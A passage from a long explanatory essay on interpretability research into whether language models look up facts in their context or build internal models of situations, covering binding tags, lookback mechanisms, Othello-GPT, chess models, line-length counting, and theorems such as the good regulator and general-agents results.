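A transformer can use a version of the induction procedure. It finds the earlier place where the last *n* tokens occurred and outputs the token that came next. This fails only if some run of *n* tokens appears twice. For a random string of *L* tokens drawn from an alphabet of *D*, the chance of such a repeat is below *L*²/*D*ⁿ, which is less than 0.8 per cent for 300 tokens, 26 letters and *n* = 5. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this, and found evidence that trained transformers do something similar. When they planted duplicate runs in the test strings, accuracy held up for runs of four tokens or fewer and started to fall at five.

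One set of tests compared two families of pretrained language models, Pythia, which are transformers, and Mamba, which have a fixed-size state. Both were trained on the same data. The models were given an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model tested (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). Yet the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text, and the larger ones may have had enough bits in their state for the contexts tested, so lack of room may not be the whole explanation. A fixed-state model also has to learn to store the whole context in its state and retrieve any part of it.

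One variant of the experiment isolates the advantage of waiting to select information until the question is known. The model must find a short run of tokens in a longer string and report what follows it. The string and the answer stay the same, but the short run comes either before or after the string. When it comes after, fixed-state models do poorly on strings longer than those in their training. When it comes first, they do perfectly at every length tested, because they can remember the short run and ignore everything that doesn't match.

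These results date from 2024 and concern fairly small models. Fixed-state models need less memory on long inputs and are better at tracking a small state over a long sequence, so Jelassi and colleagues did not conclude that transformers are better overall. They recommended hybrids that add something like attention to a fixed-state model. Developers have since released hybrids that keep some attention layers among the fixed-state ones, which suggests they still found look-up hard to replace.

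### Tags that connect a name with a fact

An induction head relies on one token having followed another earlier in the text, but facts are seldom arranged that way. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses pairs of sentences with the same wording, such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. The word "lives" follows both names, so it doesn't distinguish Bob's city from Alice's. To answer "Bangkok", the network needs some way to keep Bob associated with Thailand and Alice with France, which psychologists call binding.

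One way would be to write "lives in Thailand" into the activation at "Bob". (The mask rules out that exact spot, because "Thailand" comes later, but the network could write the completed fact at the end of the sentence.) Feng and Steinhardt found that the network uses tags instead. It adds one vector to the activation at "Alice" and a partner vector to the activation at "France", and a different pair of vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand". In simplified notation, for pair number *k*:

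activation at the name = vector for the name + name tag *k*

activation at the country = vector for the country + country tag *k*

When a question mentions Bob, the network finds the country whose tag is paired with Bob's. Nothing else in the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand" affects the answer.

If this is right, swapping the country tags without changing the words should make the network answer as if Alice lived in Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second country tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. In LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters, accuracy, scored against the original pairs, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the name tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, as expected, because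 each name's tag matched its original country's again. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

Tags estimated from other tasks also worked. With three pairs, where guessing is right a third of the time, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags. The network thus appears to have a general-purpose labelling system. Feng and Steinhardt report one exception, a question-answering task for which the model uses a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

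Later work examined what the tags contain. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a small part of the activation that mainly encodes order (first item, second item and so on), and changing that part changes which things the model links together. Order alone becomes unreliable as lists grow. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, found that retrieval by order works well for items near the beginning or end of a context but not reliably in the middle, where models also use the words themselves and more direct pointers to the answer.

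### The lookback mechanism

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a complete look-up from story to answer, using stories about what people believe. In one story, Bob and Carla work at the same restaurant. Bob pours beer into an opaque bottle, then Carla pours coffee into an opaque cup.

The model then has to answer "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" If the question is about the cup instead, the right answer is "unknown", because Bob didn't see Carla fill it. Many smaller models do badly at this. Prakash and colleagues studied three models that usually succeed: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

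The mechanism is called a lookback. The network makes two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, sits next to information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the information is needed. There it forms a query that matches the address, and attention copies the payload to that position. An induction head is simpler, because it labels only the place where the information is and uses the current token as the query.

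Answering the question about Bob takes two lookbacks in a row. The layer numbers are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

| Layers | Position | What the activation carries |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | tags: first person, first object |
| 33–38 | "beer" | copies of both tags, and a tag of its own: first drink |
| 34–52 | the colon after "Answer" | first drink |
| from 56 | the colon after "Answer" | beer |

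The question supplies pointers for "first person" and "first object", which match the address at "beer". This match fetches the tag "first drink", which then acts as a pointer that fetches the word "beer".

The most informative experiment tests the stage at which the colon carries only "first drink". Prakash and colleagues took a story that mentions beer and then coffee, and whose correct answer is coffee. They paired it with a story about other drinks, whose correct answer is tea, the first one mentioned. Then they copied the activation at the colon from the second story's run into the first's. The output should change to "tea" if that activation contained the answer, and remain "coffee" if it contained nothing relevant. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model instead answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activation evidently carried an instruction to take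 the first drink, which in the new context was beer. From layer 56 on, the same operation produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories.

Other interventions tested the earlier steps. Exchanging the address and payload at the two drinks, in layers 33 to 38, made the model give the other drink. Exchanging the tags at the people and objects in the story had the same effect, but only when the experimenters held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the answer mostly stayed the same, as the theory predicts, because a change in the original tag reaches both the address and the pointer, so they still match.

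When a story also says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, a third lookback gives the model access to what Carla did. Copying activations at that sentence alone changed the answer only up to layer 23, and copying them at the question alone changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were copied, as expected if the two places hold an address and a pointer that must match. Prakash and colleagues think this lookback probably fetches Carla's tag, but that is less certain.

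The stories are short and uniform, and the interventions used only cases that the model had answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues obtained similar results with the other two models. They also did so with three people instead of two, but only in Qwen and only for stories in which nobody observes anyone. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, they could repeat only some of the experiments. The same kinds of tag were in different parts of the activations there, so a tool built to read them in one sort of story might fail in another. A more important limitation is that each vessel is filled only once and nothing changes afterwards. The answer, unless it is "unknown", is always a word in the text that was correct when it appeared and still is. Ann's key, by contrast, moves twice. A long series of changes is a different problem, because each update that depends on the last must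 take place in a deeper layer.

### What this means for the search

If a model works this way, looking for a complete map at the end of the story is the wrong approach. A researcher might train a probe on the activation at the last full stop to read what Bob thinks is in the bottle. The probe could fail even though the model answers every such question correctly, because the answer arrives only after the question, in layer 56, at the position where the model uses it. The failure would show that the answer was not available in that form at the full stop, but not whether the model could work it out.

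It would be better to look for the parts of a look-up, which are the positions that carry tags, the later activations that match them, and the heads that connect the two. The "beer" experiment suggests testing this with two stories chosen so that copying a pointer leads to a different answer from copying the content. In most simple patching experiments, both lead to the same answer, so a researcher who sees the answer change may conclude that the activation contained the answer when it contained only a pointer to it. Experimenters may also need to change two positions at once, because changing an address without its pointer may break the connection.

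### Pointers are representations too

The network still contains representations on this account. The tag "first drink" is an internal state that stands for something in the story, and altering it changes the answer predictably. The text contains no such tags, so the network must construct them. A defender of the look-up view can claim that the network represents less than a full record of the situation. It has something like a library catalogue, which lists where the books are without repeating what they say.

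Under Li and colleagues' definition, a network with such a catalogue has no learned world model of who lives where, whether the probe is linear or can multiply. Suppose that the sentences about Alice and Bob vary only in the names and countries, and that the activations contain only words and tags. To read off where Alice lives, a function has to find which name is "Alice" and select the country from the same pair, which requires multiplying one piece of information by another. A linear probe can only add, so it fails, just as it fails on the words of the nine stories about the key. A probe that can multiply would succeed on the activations, but it would also succeed on the text, so the model would not count as learned. Yet the network has organised the facts so that a single step of attention, which does multiply, can find the right one.

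The mechanism also allows any kind of payload. In the restaurant stories the payload is a tag or a word from the text, but Prakash and colleagues point out that the position being read may contain information gathered from many earlier tokens. In the story about Ann, the payload at the second full stop might be "key, now in blue". A head that fetched it would be doing a look-up by any definition, but it would be reading from an up-to-date record of the situation. So to support the look-up view over its rival, an interpreter has to show both that the model retrieves the payload and what the payload contains.

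## The case that language models build an internal model of the situation

A look-up can retrieve worked-out facts as easily as words, so evidence for an internal model has to come from what the activations contain. The most useful texts imply a fact without stating it, because a network that only stored and retrieved words would have no statement of that fact to retrieve.

### Beakers, chests and keys

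Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such facts in two pretrained language models, BART and T5, using texts from Alchemy and TextWorld. An Alchemy text lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. A TextWorld text is the transcript of a computer-generated adventure game in which the player opens chests and picks up keys. Li, Nye and Andreas trained the models further on these texts, froze the weights, and then trained a linear probe to read the final state of the beakers or game world from the models' internal representations.

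In Alchemy, the probe received only the activations at the words that first describe each beaker. Those words give the beaker's original contents, so if the contents later change and the probe predicts them correctly, the information must come from what the network added. The table compares the percentages correct for T5 and three baselines. An item (a beaker in Alchemy, an object or pair of objects in TextWorld) counts as correct only if every fact about it is correct, and a situation counts as correct only if everything in it is correct.

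| Basis of the prediction | Alchemy, items | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, items | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The third row shows that 62.7 per cent of the beakers ended up as they began. Even if the probe was correct on all of those, it must also have been correct on about a third of the beakers that changed, since (75.5 − 62.7) / 37.3 is 0.34. That is better than the baselines but far from dependable, and the probe got all the beakers right in only one text out of seven.

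Most of the ability came from training on ordinary text. The probe still got 74.1 per cent of beakers right when applied to a T5 that had no extra training on Alchemy, though it got only 4.3 per cent of complete situations right. It got 62.8 per cent of beakers right on a network trained only on Alchemy, about the same as assuming that nothing changed.

Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether the models use this information by editing their activations. They used two texts that start with the same beakers, but one goes on to empty the first beaker and the other to empty the second. In the first text's activations, they replaced those at the second beaker's description with the ones from the second text. The resulting mixture, which no real text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. T5 then wrote instructions compatible with two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time, compared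 with 37.9 per cent for the unmodified first text. For BART the figure rose from 20.4 to 57.7 per cent.

When the model writes its next instruction, it evidently draws on the activations at the beaker's description. The information it retrieves there includes the fact that the beaker is now empty, which contradicts the wording of the description. The model is thus looking back at its context and finding an updated fact there, a possibility that the restaurant stories in the lookback study left open.

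Unlike the models described so far, BART and T5 read text with an encoder that has no causal mask, so a later instruction can alter the activations at an earlier word. Even so, in TextWorld, where the same object is mentioned repeatedly, its state could be read most accurately from the last mention, though the first was nearly as good (97.6 against 95.9 per cent of items for T5).

### A game without a board

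Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer masked transformer, Othello-GPT, on a much barer kind of text, lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are full from the start. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5, that discs have colours or that there is a board at all.

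The context contains the moves but not the board, which is why this case matters so much to the dispute between the two views. A game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. If white replies with C6, this traps the disc on D5 diagonally and turns it white again, and black may then play D6. If white replies with C4 instead, D5 stays black and D6 is illegal. Whether D6 is legal therefore depends on the colour of D5, a square for which the network has no token. Forty moves later, a disc may have changed colour several times. The network can look up any earlier move, but no earlier token gives the disc's present colour, so the network still has to work out what the moves did.

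Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

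They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer, which can do a little computation itself, had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25 per cent, so the probe was not simply computing the board from traces of the moves. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer.

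For the interventions, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activation at the last move in small steps until the probe classified one square as having changed colour. They repeated the adjustment in every later layer because the network otherwise partly restored the original colour from activations they had not changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The average number of errors, measured against the edited board, fell from 2.68 before the intervention to 0.12 after it.

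In half of the 2,000 test cases, no legal game could reach the edited board. The edits worked just as well in these cases, reducing the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that relied on matching the current game to similar games from its training would have had nothing to match. Othello-GPT seems to compute legal moves from whatever board its activations represent.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes left some doubt about how much the nonlinear probe was computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 90.9 per cent accuracy in the first layer and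 99.6 per cent in the seventh. On the same network, a linear probe for black, white and empty never got above 75 per cent.

The difference arises because the current player is black on one move and white on the next, so translating "mine" into "black" means combining it with whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot do this, just as it could not combine Ann's box with Bob's swap. The network had organised the board to suit the rules, which depend on whose disc it is rather than on its colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies at each layer.

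The new labels also made the interventions much simpler. Adding the probe's "mine" vector for a square was enough to change the owner of the disc there, and left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" vector removed the disc and left an average of 0.02. The average without an edit was about 2.7. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the probes and also reported near-perfect edits.

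Part of this board comes from a simple look-up. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its token has occurred, and Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy this information to each later position. A linear probe applied after those heads told empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025, occupancy would not count as a learned model, because a linear function can read it directly from the list of moves, but the colours would, because they depend on the moves nonlinearly.

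At each move, the network probably works out the board largely afresh from the list of moves, perhaps reusing partial results from earlier positions. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating a single stored board after each move would require a layer for every move, and the network has eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves. They did find that the activations encode which discs the latest move turned over, which a step-by-step procedure would need. But they also found heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which fits better with working from the whole list. If the network does work this way, the context is its outside memory and the board is an internal model, and it needs both for every prediction.

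Othello transcripts also favour an internal model about as strongly as any text could, because the network must predict a legal move after every token, and any part of the board may affect which moves are legal. Most words in a story do not depend on where the key is, so training on ordinary prose puts much less pressure on a network to work out the key's location before it is needed.

### One model or many local rules

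*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report from a training programme, raises a different objection. It suggests that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the write-up of a bachelor's thesis, gives the general form of such a rule, which applies when, in a given direction from a given square, there are a certain number of "mine" discs to turn over before the first "yours" disc. The interim report also found that the representation of the board often strengthens and weakens again across the layers, as one would expect if many rules were each adding to it or subtracting from it. The report could not rule out that the network also has a single compact procedure, but its best guess was a bag of heuristics.

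Some results from Nanda and colleagues suggest the same thing. From about the thirtieth move on, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets all 64 squares right. This remained true when they required only the squares that make each move legal to be correct. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler cue may be enough. Yet when they edited the network's internal board in the second half of games, its predictions still followed the edit, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without it. The network therefore seems to have several ways of finding legal moves, one of which uses the board.

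The implications of the objection depend on what the model was wanted for. The objection is about how the network computes the board, so it doesn't undermine the probing and editing results. An internal board state can be accurate, readable by a probe and used by the network even if many small rules produced it, and the 2025 definition doesn't restrict how a network arrives at its model.

Another reply is that a transformer has no loops. A programmer would write one procedure for turning over discs and run it for each direction from each square. A transformer runs each layer once, so it needs a separate copy of the procedure for each place it might apply. One reader of the interim report therefore suggested that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best the architecture allows. If the rules differ only in square, direction and number, they amount to one general rule written out in full.

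This defence holds only to the extent that the copies are complete. A general procedure works for a pattern of discs that never came up in training, whereas a collection of separately learned rules may not include one that covers it. The difference may not matter for judging whether Othello-GPT can play Othello, but it does matter for predicting where it will fail.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy by an unsupervised method, and finding that the different models learned highly similar features. They regard this as considerably stronger than the earlier evidence. The result makes it unlikely that the board representation was a quirk of one small network, but it does not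 settle the dispute about local rules, because seven networks trained on the same task could all learn the same rules.

Depth appears to matter more than the choice of model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that deeper Othello networks fully develop a representation of the board in their middle layers and use it there, while shallow networks do not use it causally.

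### Chess from human games

The success with Othello at first seemed to require artificial data, in the form of millions of random games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games from human championships, but it predicted illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best probe had an error rate of 9.4 per cent. Language models learn from what people write, so a method that worked only with random games would have been of little use for understanding them.

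*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used simple prompts to test whether a transformer could keep track of chess pieces, without examining its activations. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human Othello games, and trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from a public database. The networks read the games one character at a time in standard notation, which gives the piece and the square it moves to. For instance, White's move "Nf3" usually leaves g1 empty, but the notation doesn't include "g1".

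The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, since all 100 games Karvonen sampled differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. Linear probes identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent on the same network with random weights.

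Karvonen edited the network's internal board to remove a piece that the network was about to move. He subtracted the corresponding vector from the activations and left the text of the game unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5 per cent of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without that piece, and the illegal moves were usually attempts to move it. With the edit, 92 per cent were legal. The edits had more side effects than in Othello, and removing one pawn lowered the probes' confidence about the others.

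Human games, unlike random ones, also reflect the skill of the players. A linear probe on the network's activations classified players as weak (rated below 1550) or strong (above 2050) with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a network with random weights. The notation contains no ratings, so the network had to infer the players' strength from their moves. Karvonen derived a "skill" vector from the difference between strong and weak games and added it to the activations. This raised the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began with 20 random moves. He suggests that the network normally treats such an opening as a sign of weak players and plays weakly to match. If so, its internal model represents the players' skill as well as the position of the pieces.

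### Counting characters in a line

These networks were small and learned only a game. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues examined a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, doing a task it had learned from ordinary text. Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that continues such a text has to predict where the next break comes.

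A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only token numbers, which do not indicate how many characters each token has. In one of the study's examples, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has reached 42 with the words "also called". If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters and the word fits. "Aluminum" would make it 51, so the model should predict a line break first. To do this, it needs the length of the current line, the maximum width, the difference between the two and the length of the next word. The first three can be worked out from the text but are not stated in it. For example, the model has to infer the maximum width from where earlier lines ended.

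Gurnee and colleagues found internal states for all four quantities. As early as layer 1, a linear probe accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the number of characters so far. That is too early for the network to have passed a running total from token to token, so it must collect the token lengths in parallel. Many attention heads contribute to the result.

The model represents the count as a position on a curve rather than as a single number that grows along the line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on this curve, which twists through about six dimensions. Ten internal features together cover the curve. One responds when the count is between roughly 35 and 55, for example, and another when it is between 45 and 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a certain location. The curve keeps neighbouring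 counts close together and distant ones apart without using a separate dimension for each number. The representation is not very precise, as probes for the exact count are typically off by about five characters.

Some attention heads detect how close the end of the line is by comparing the curve for the current count with the curve for the line width. Each head rotates one curve relative to the other so that the match is strongest when the two quantities differ by a certain amount. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate the remaining space. They do this subtraction with the same query-key matching that attention uses to look things up in the text.

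Interventions confirmed that the model uses the count. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional part of the activations that represents the count, the model's predictions became substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing that part with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. They also constructed character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the counting.

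The model computes line length at every word, even though a line break is possible only about once every ten words. This is evidence against a strict version of the look-up view, in which a network works nothing out until it is needed for a prediction. However, line length is a simple feature of the situation. The count is useful at short notice and takes only a layer or two to compute, and neither may be true of the contents of a box in a story.

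### States that a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) returns to this task with newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a new way of reading activations, the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token now or later, averaged over many texts. The lens is meant to show which concepts the model is ready to put into words, but it covers only concepts named by a single token.

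The researchers gave the model a passage with lines of fixed width and varied the task. When the model continued the passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across 11 passages.

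The model thus represented line length in one form to lay out its text and produced it in another form when asked. A researcher using only the Jacobian lens would have concluded that the model was not tracking line length at all while it continued the text. This result also gives some support to the look-up view, because the reportable form appears only when a question requires it.

A state can also appear in the lens without affecting the model's current task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After the researchers swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. The network evidently has more than one record of the language and uses different records for different tasks.

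The language of a passage usually stays the same throughout, which makes it easier to represent than the location of a key that moves twice in three sentences. An arithmetic example comes closer to a changing state. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. The intermediate results appear nowhere in the text, and the model computes each result from the previous one within a single prediction.

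In a broader test, the researchers suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer questions about as well as before when it only had to pick out the relevant part of a passage. Under the heaviest suppression, its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Suppression also worsened some predictions in ordinary text, including ones that depended on the historical setting of a speech or the subject of a clinical paper, which the model had to infer from the surrounding text. This model seems to rely on partly different mechanisms to retrieve what a text states and to use what it implies, so evidence that it does one need not count against its doing the other.

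## Whether a competent system must contain a model

The evidence for internal models so far comes from networks whose internals researchers probed. Some theorists think that success at a task would be enough evidence, because any system that does its task well must contain a model of its world. If that were true in the sense interpreters care about, a language model that could always locate Ann's key would have to hold a record of where it is. Several theorems reach roughly this conclusion, but they define "model" differently and rest on assumptions that a language model may not meet.

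### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator whose actions R combine with the events S in a system to produce outcomes Z. For example, the weather might be cold, mild or warm with equal probability, and a controller might be able to heat a building, cool it or do nothing. If it heats on cold days, cools on warm days and does nothing on mild ones, the building is always comfortable.

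Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy takes one definite action for each event in the system, so its behaviour is a function h from the system's events S to the regulator's actions R. This function makes the regulator a model of the system, in their sense. They conclude that a brain must form models of its environment to the extent that it is successful and efficient in keeping its owner alive.

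The main step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator never lets the same event lead to different outcomes. Suppose the controller tosses a coin on mild days and overheats the building half the time. The outcome is then "comfortable" with probability 5/6 and "too hot" with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so this controller is not optimal. If several actions lead to the same outcome for a given event, the regulator can drop all but one of them, which leaves a function from events to actions.

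The result is weaker than the article's title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complex. Richens and colleagues, whose own theorem comes next, point out that the function h can also be constant. Suppose the controller could close shutters that keep the building at 12 degrees in any weather. Closing them every day would give an entropy of zero, and this constant action would count as a model of the weather. Li and colleagues add that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

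For a text about Ann's key, the theorem's most serious limitation is that its proof leaves out how the regulator finds out which event has occurred. The proof describes the regulator by the probability of each action given the present event. A reader of the story has to work out the present situation from past sentences, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Agents that achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about a much richer kind of model, the transition function P(s′ | s, a). This function gives the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. An agent with this function could simulate its world and plan in it. Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks's proposal that intelligent behaviour needs no such model.

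The world in the theorem has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can see which state the world is in. The agent is a function that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. Goals can be sequences of up to *n* steps or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

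To see how the proof works, suppose a drawer opens on 70 per cent of pulls. A researcher does not know this figure and can only give the agent goals and watch what it does. The researcher asks the agent either to press button A and then have the drawer open on at most *r* of the next ten pulls, or to press button B and then have it open on more than *r*. The agent can't influence the drawer, so its chance of success depends on which button it presses first.

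| *r* | Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

A good agent switches from B to A at *r* = 7. The researcher can infer from this that the drawer opens on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pulls, and goals with more pulls would narrow the range. The agent does not have to be perfect, because pressing B at *r* = 7 would make its chance of success 38 per cent lower than the best achievable. Any agent with δ below 0.38 therefore still switches at the same point.

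Repeating this for every state and action yields an estimate P̂ of the whole transition function, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and *n* = 101, the limit is about 0.065 if the agent is optimal and 0.09 if it achieves only half the best possible success rate. At that lower success rate, the limit falls below 0.01 if the agent can handle goals of 10,001 steps. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the limit for an optimal agent with *n* = 101 is more than four times P, so the agent need not have learned much about such events.

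Richens and colleagues tested the method on an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. They also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate, one-step goals need not have a model of this kind. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and to worlds they can see only in part. An agent that randomizes must still favour the better button when the difference is large, so the researcher can look for the point where its preference changes.

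The researcher recovers the model from the agent's behaviour, without examining its activations. Richens and colleagues infer that the activations must also encode the model, since the activations determine the behaviour. But the agent makes only one choice for each goal, and the activations behind that choice need only contain the result of one comparison. The figure of 70 per cent could be implicit in the responses to many goals without appearing in the activations of any single run. A table that stored the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, and it would resemble the tic-tac-toe table that Li and colleagues declined to call a model. Richens and colleagues say that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else.

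The theorem also concerns general knowledge, such as how often the drawer opens, rather than the situation state. The agent in the original theorem can see whether the drawer is open now. After pressing a button, the agent doesn't need to count, because returning to the drawer and pulling again is best under either goal. The tasks in the proof therefore don't require the agent to remember anything.

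### Belief states

A predictor without direct access to the present state has to infer it from what it has observed. The theory of belief states describes the best way to do so. It is part of computational mechanics, a theory of what optimal prediction requires. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* also draws on computational mechanics in a modern commentary on Conant and Ashby.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the theory with a process that has three hidden states. In state S₀, the process outputs 0 and moves to S₁. In S₁, it outputs 1 and moves to S_R. In S_R, it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S₀. The output is 0, 1, random, 0, 1, random and so on, but an observer who starts watching at an arbitrary moment does not know which state the process is in.

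The observer's belief state is a probability for each hidden state. At the start each has probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. The process cannot have been in S₀, which writes only 0. It was in S₁ and wrote 1 with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and in S_R and wrote 1 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. The process has since moved on, so the observer now believes that it is in S_R with probability 2/3 and in S₀ with probability 1/3. Each later token calls for the same calculation, starting from the latest belief:

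| Tokens so far | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, if η is the belief written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities that the process writes token *x* while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

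η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*. The matrices are the observer's general knowledge of the process, and the belief is an estimate of its present state.

### Kept or worked out again

After "1 0" and after "1 0 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, although the beliefs are different. A recurrent network that only has to predict the next token must still distinguish the two histories to predict correctly. If its internal state were the same after both, and the next token were 1 in both cases, its updated state would also be the same, and so would its next prediction. But the correct predictions differ, since another 1 has probability 1/2 after "1 0 1" and is impossible after "1 0 1 1".

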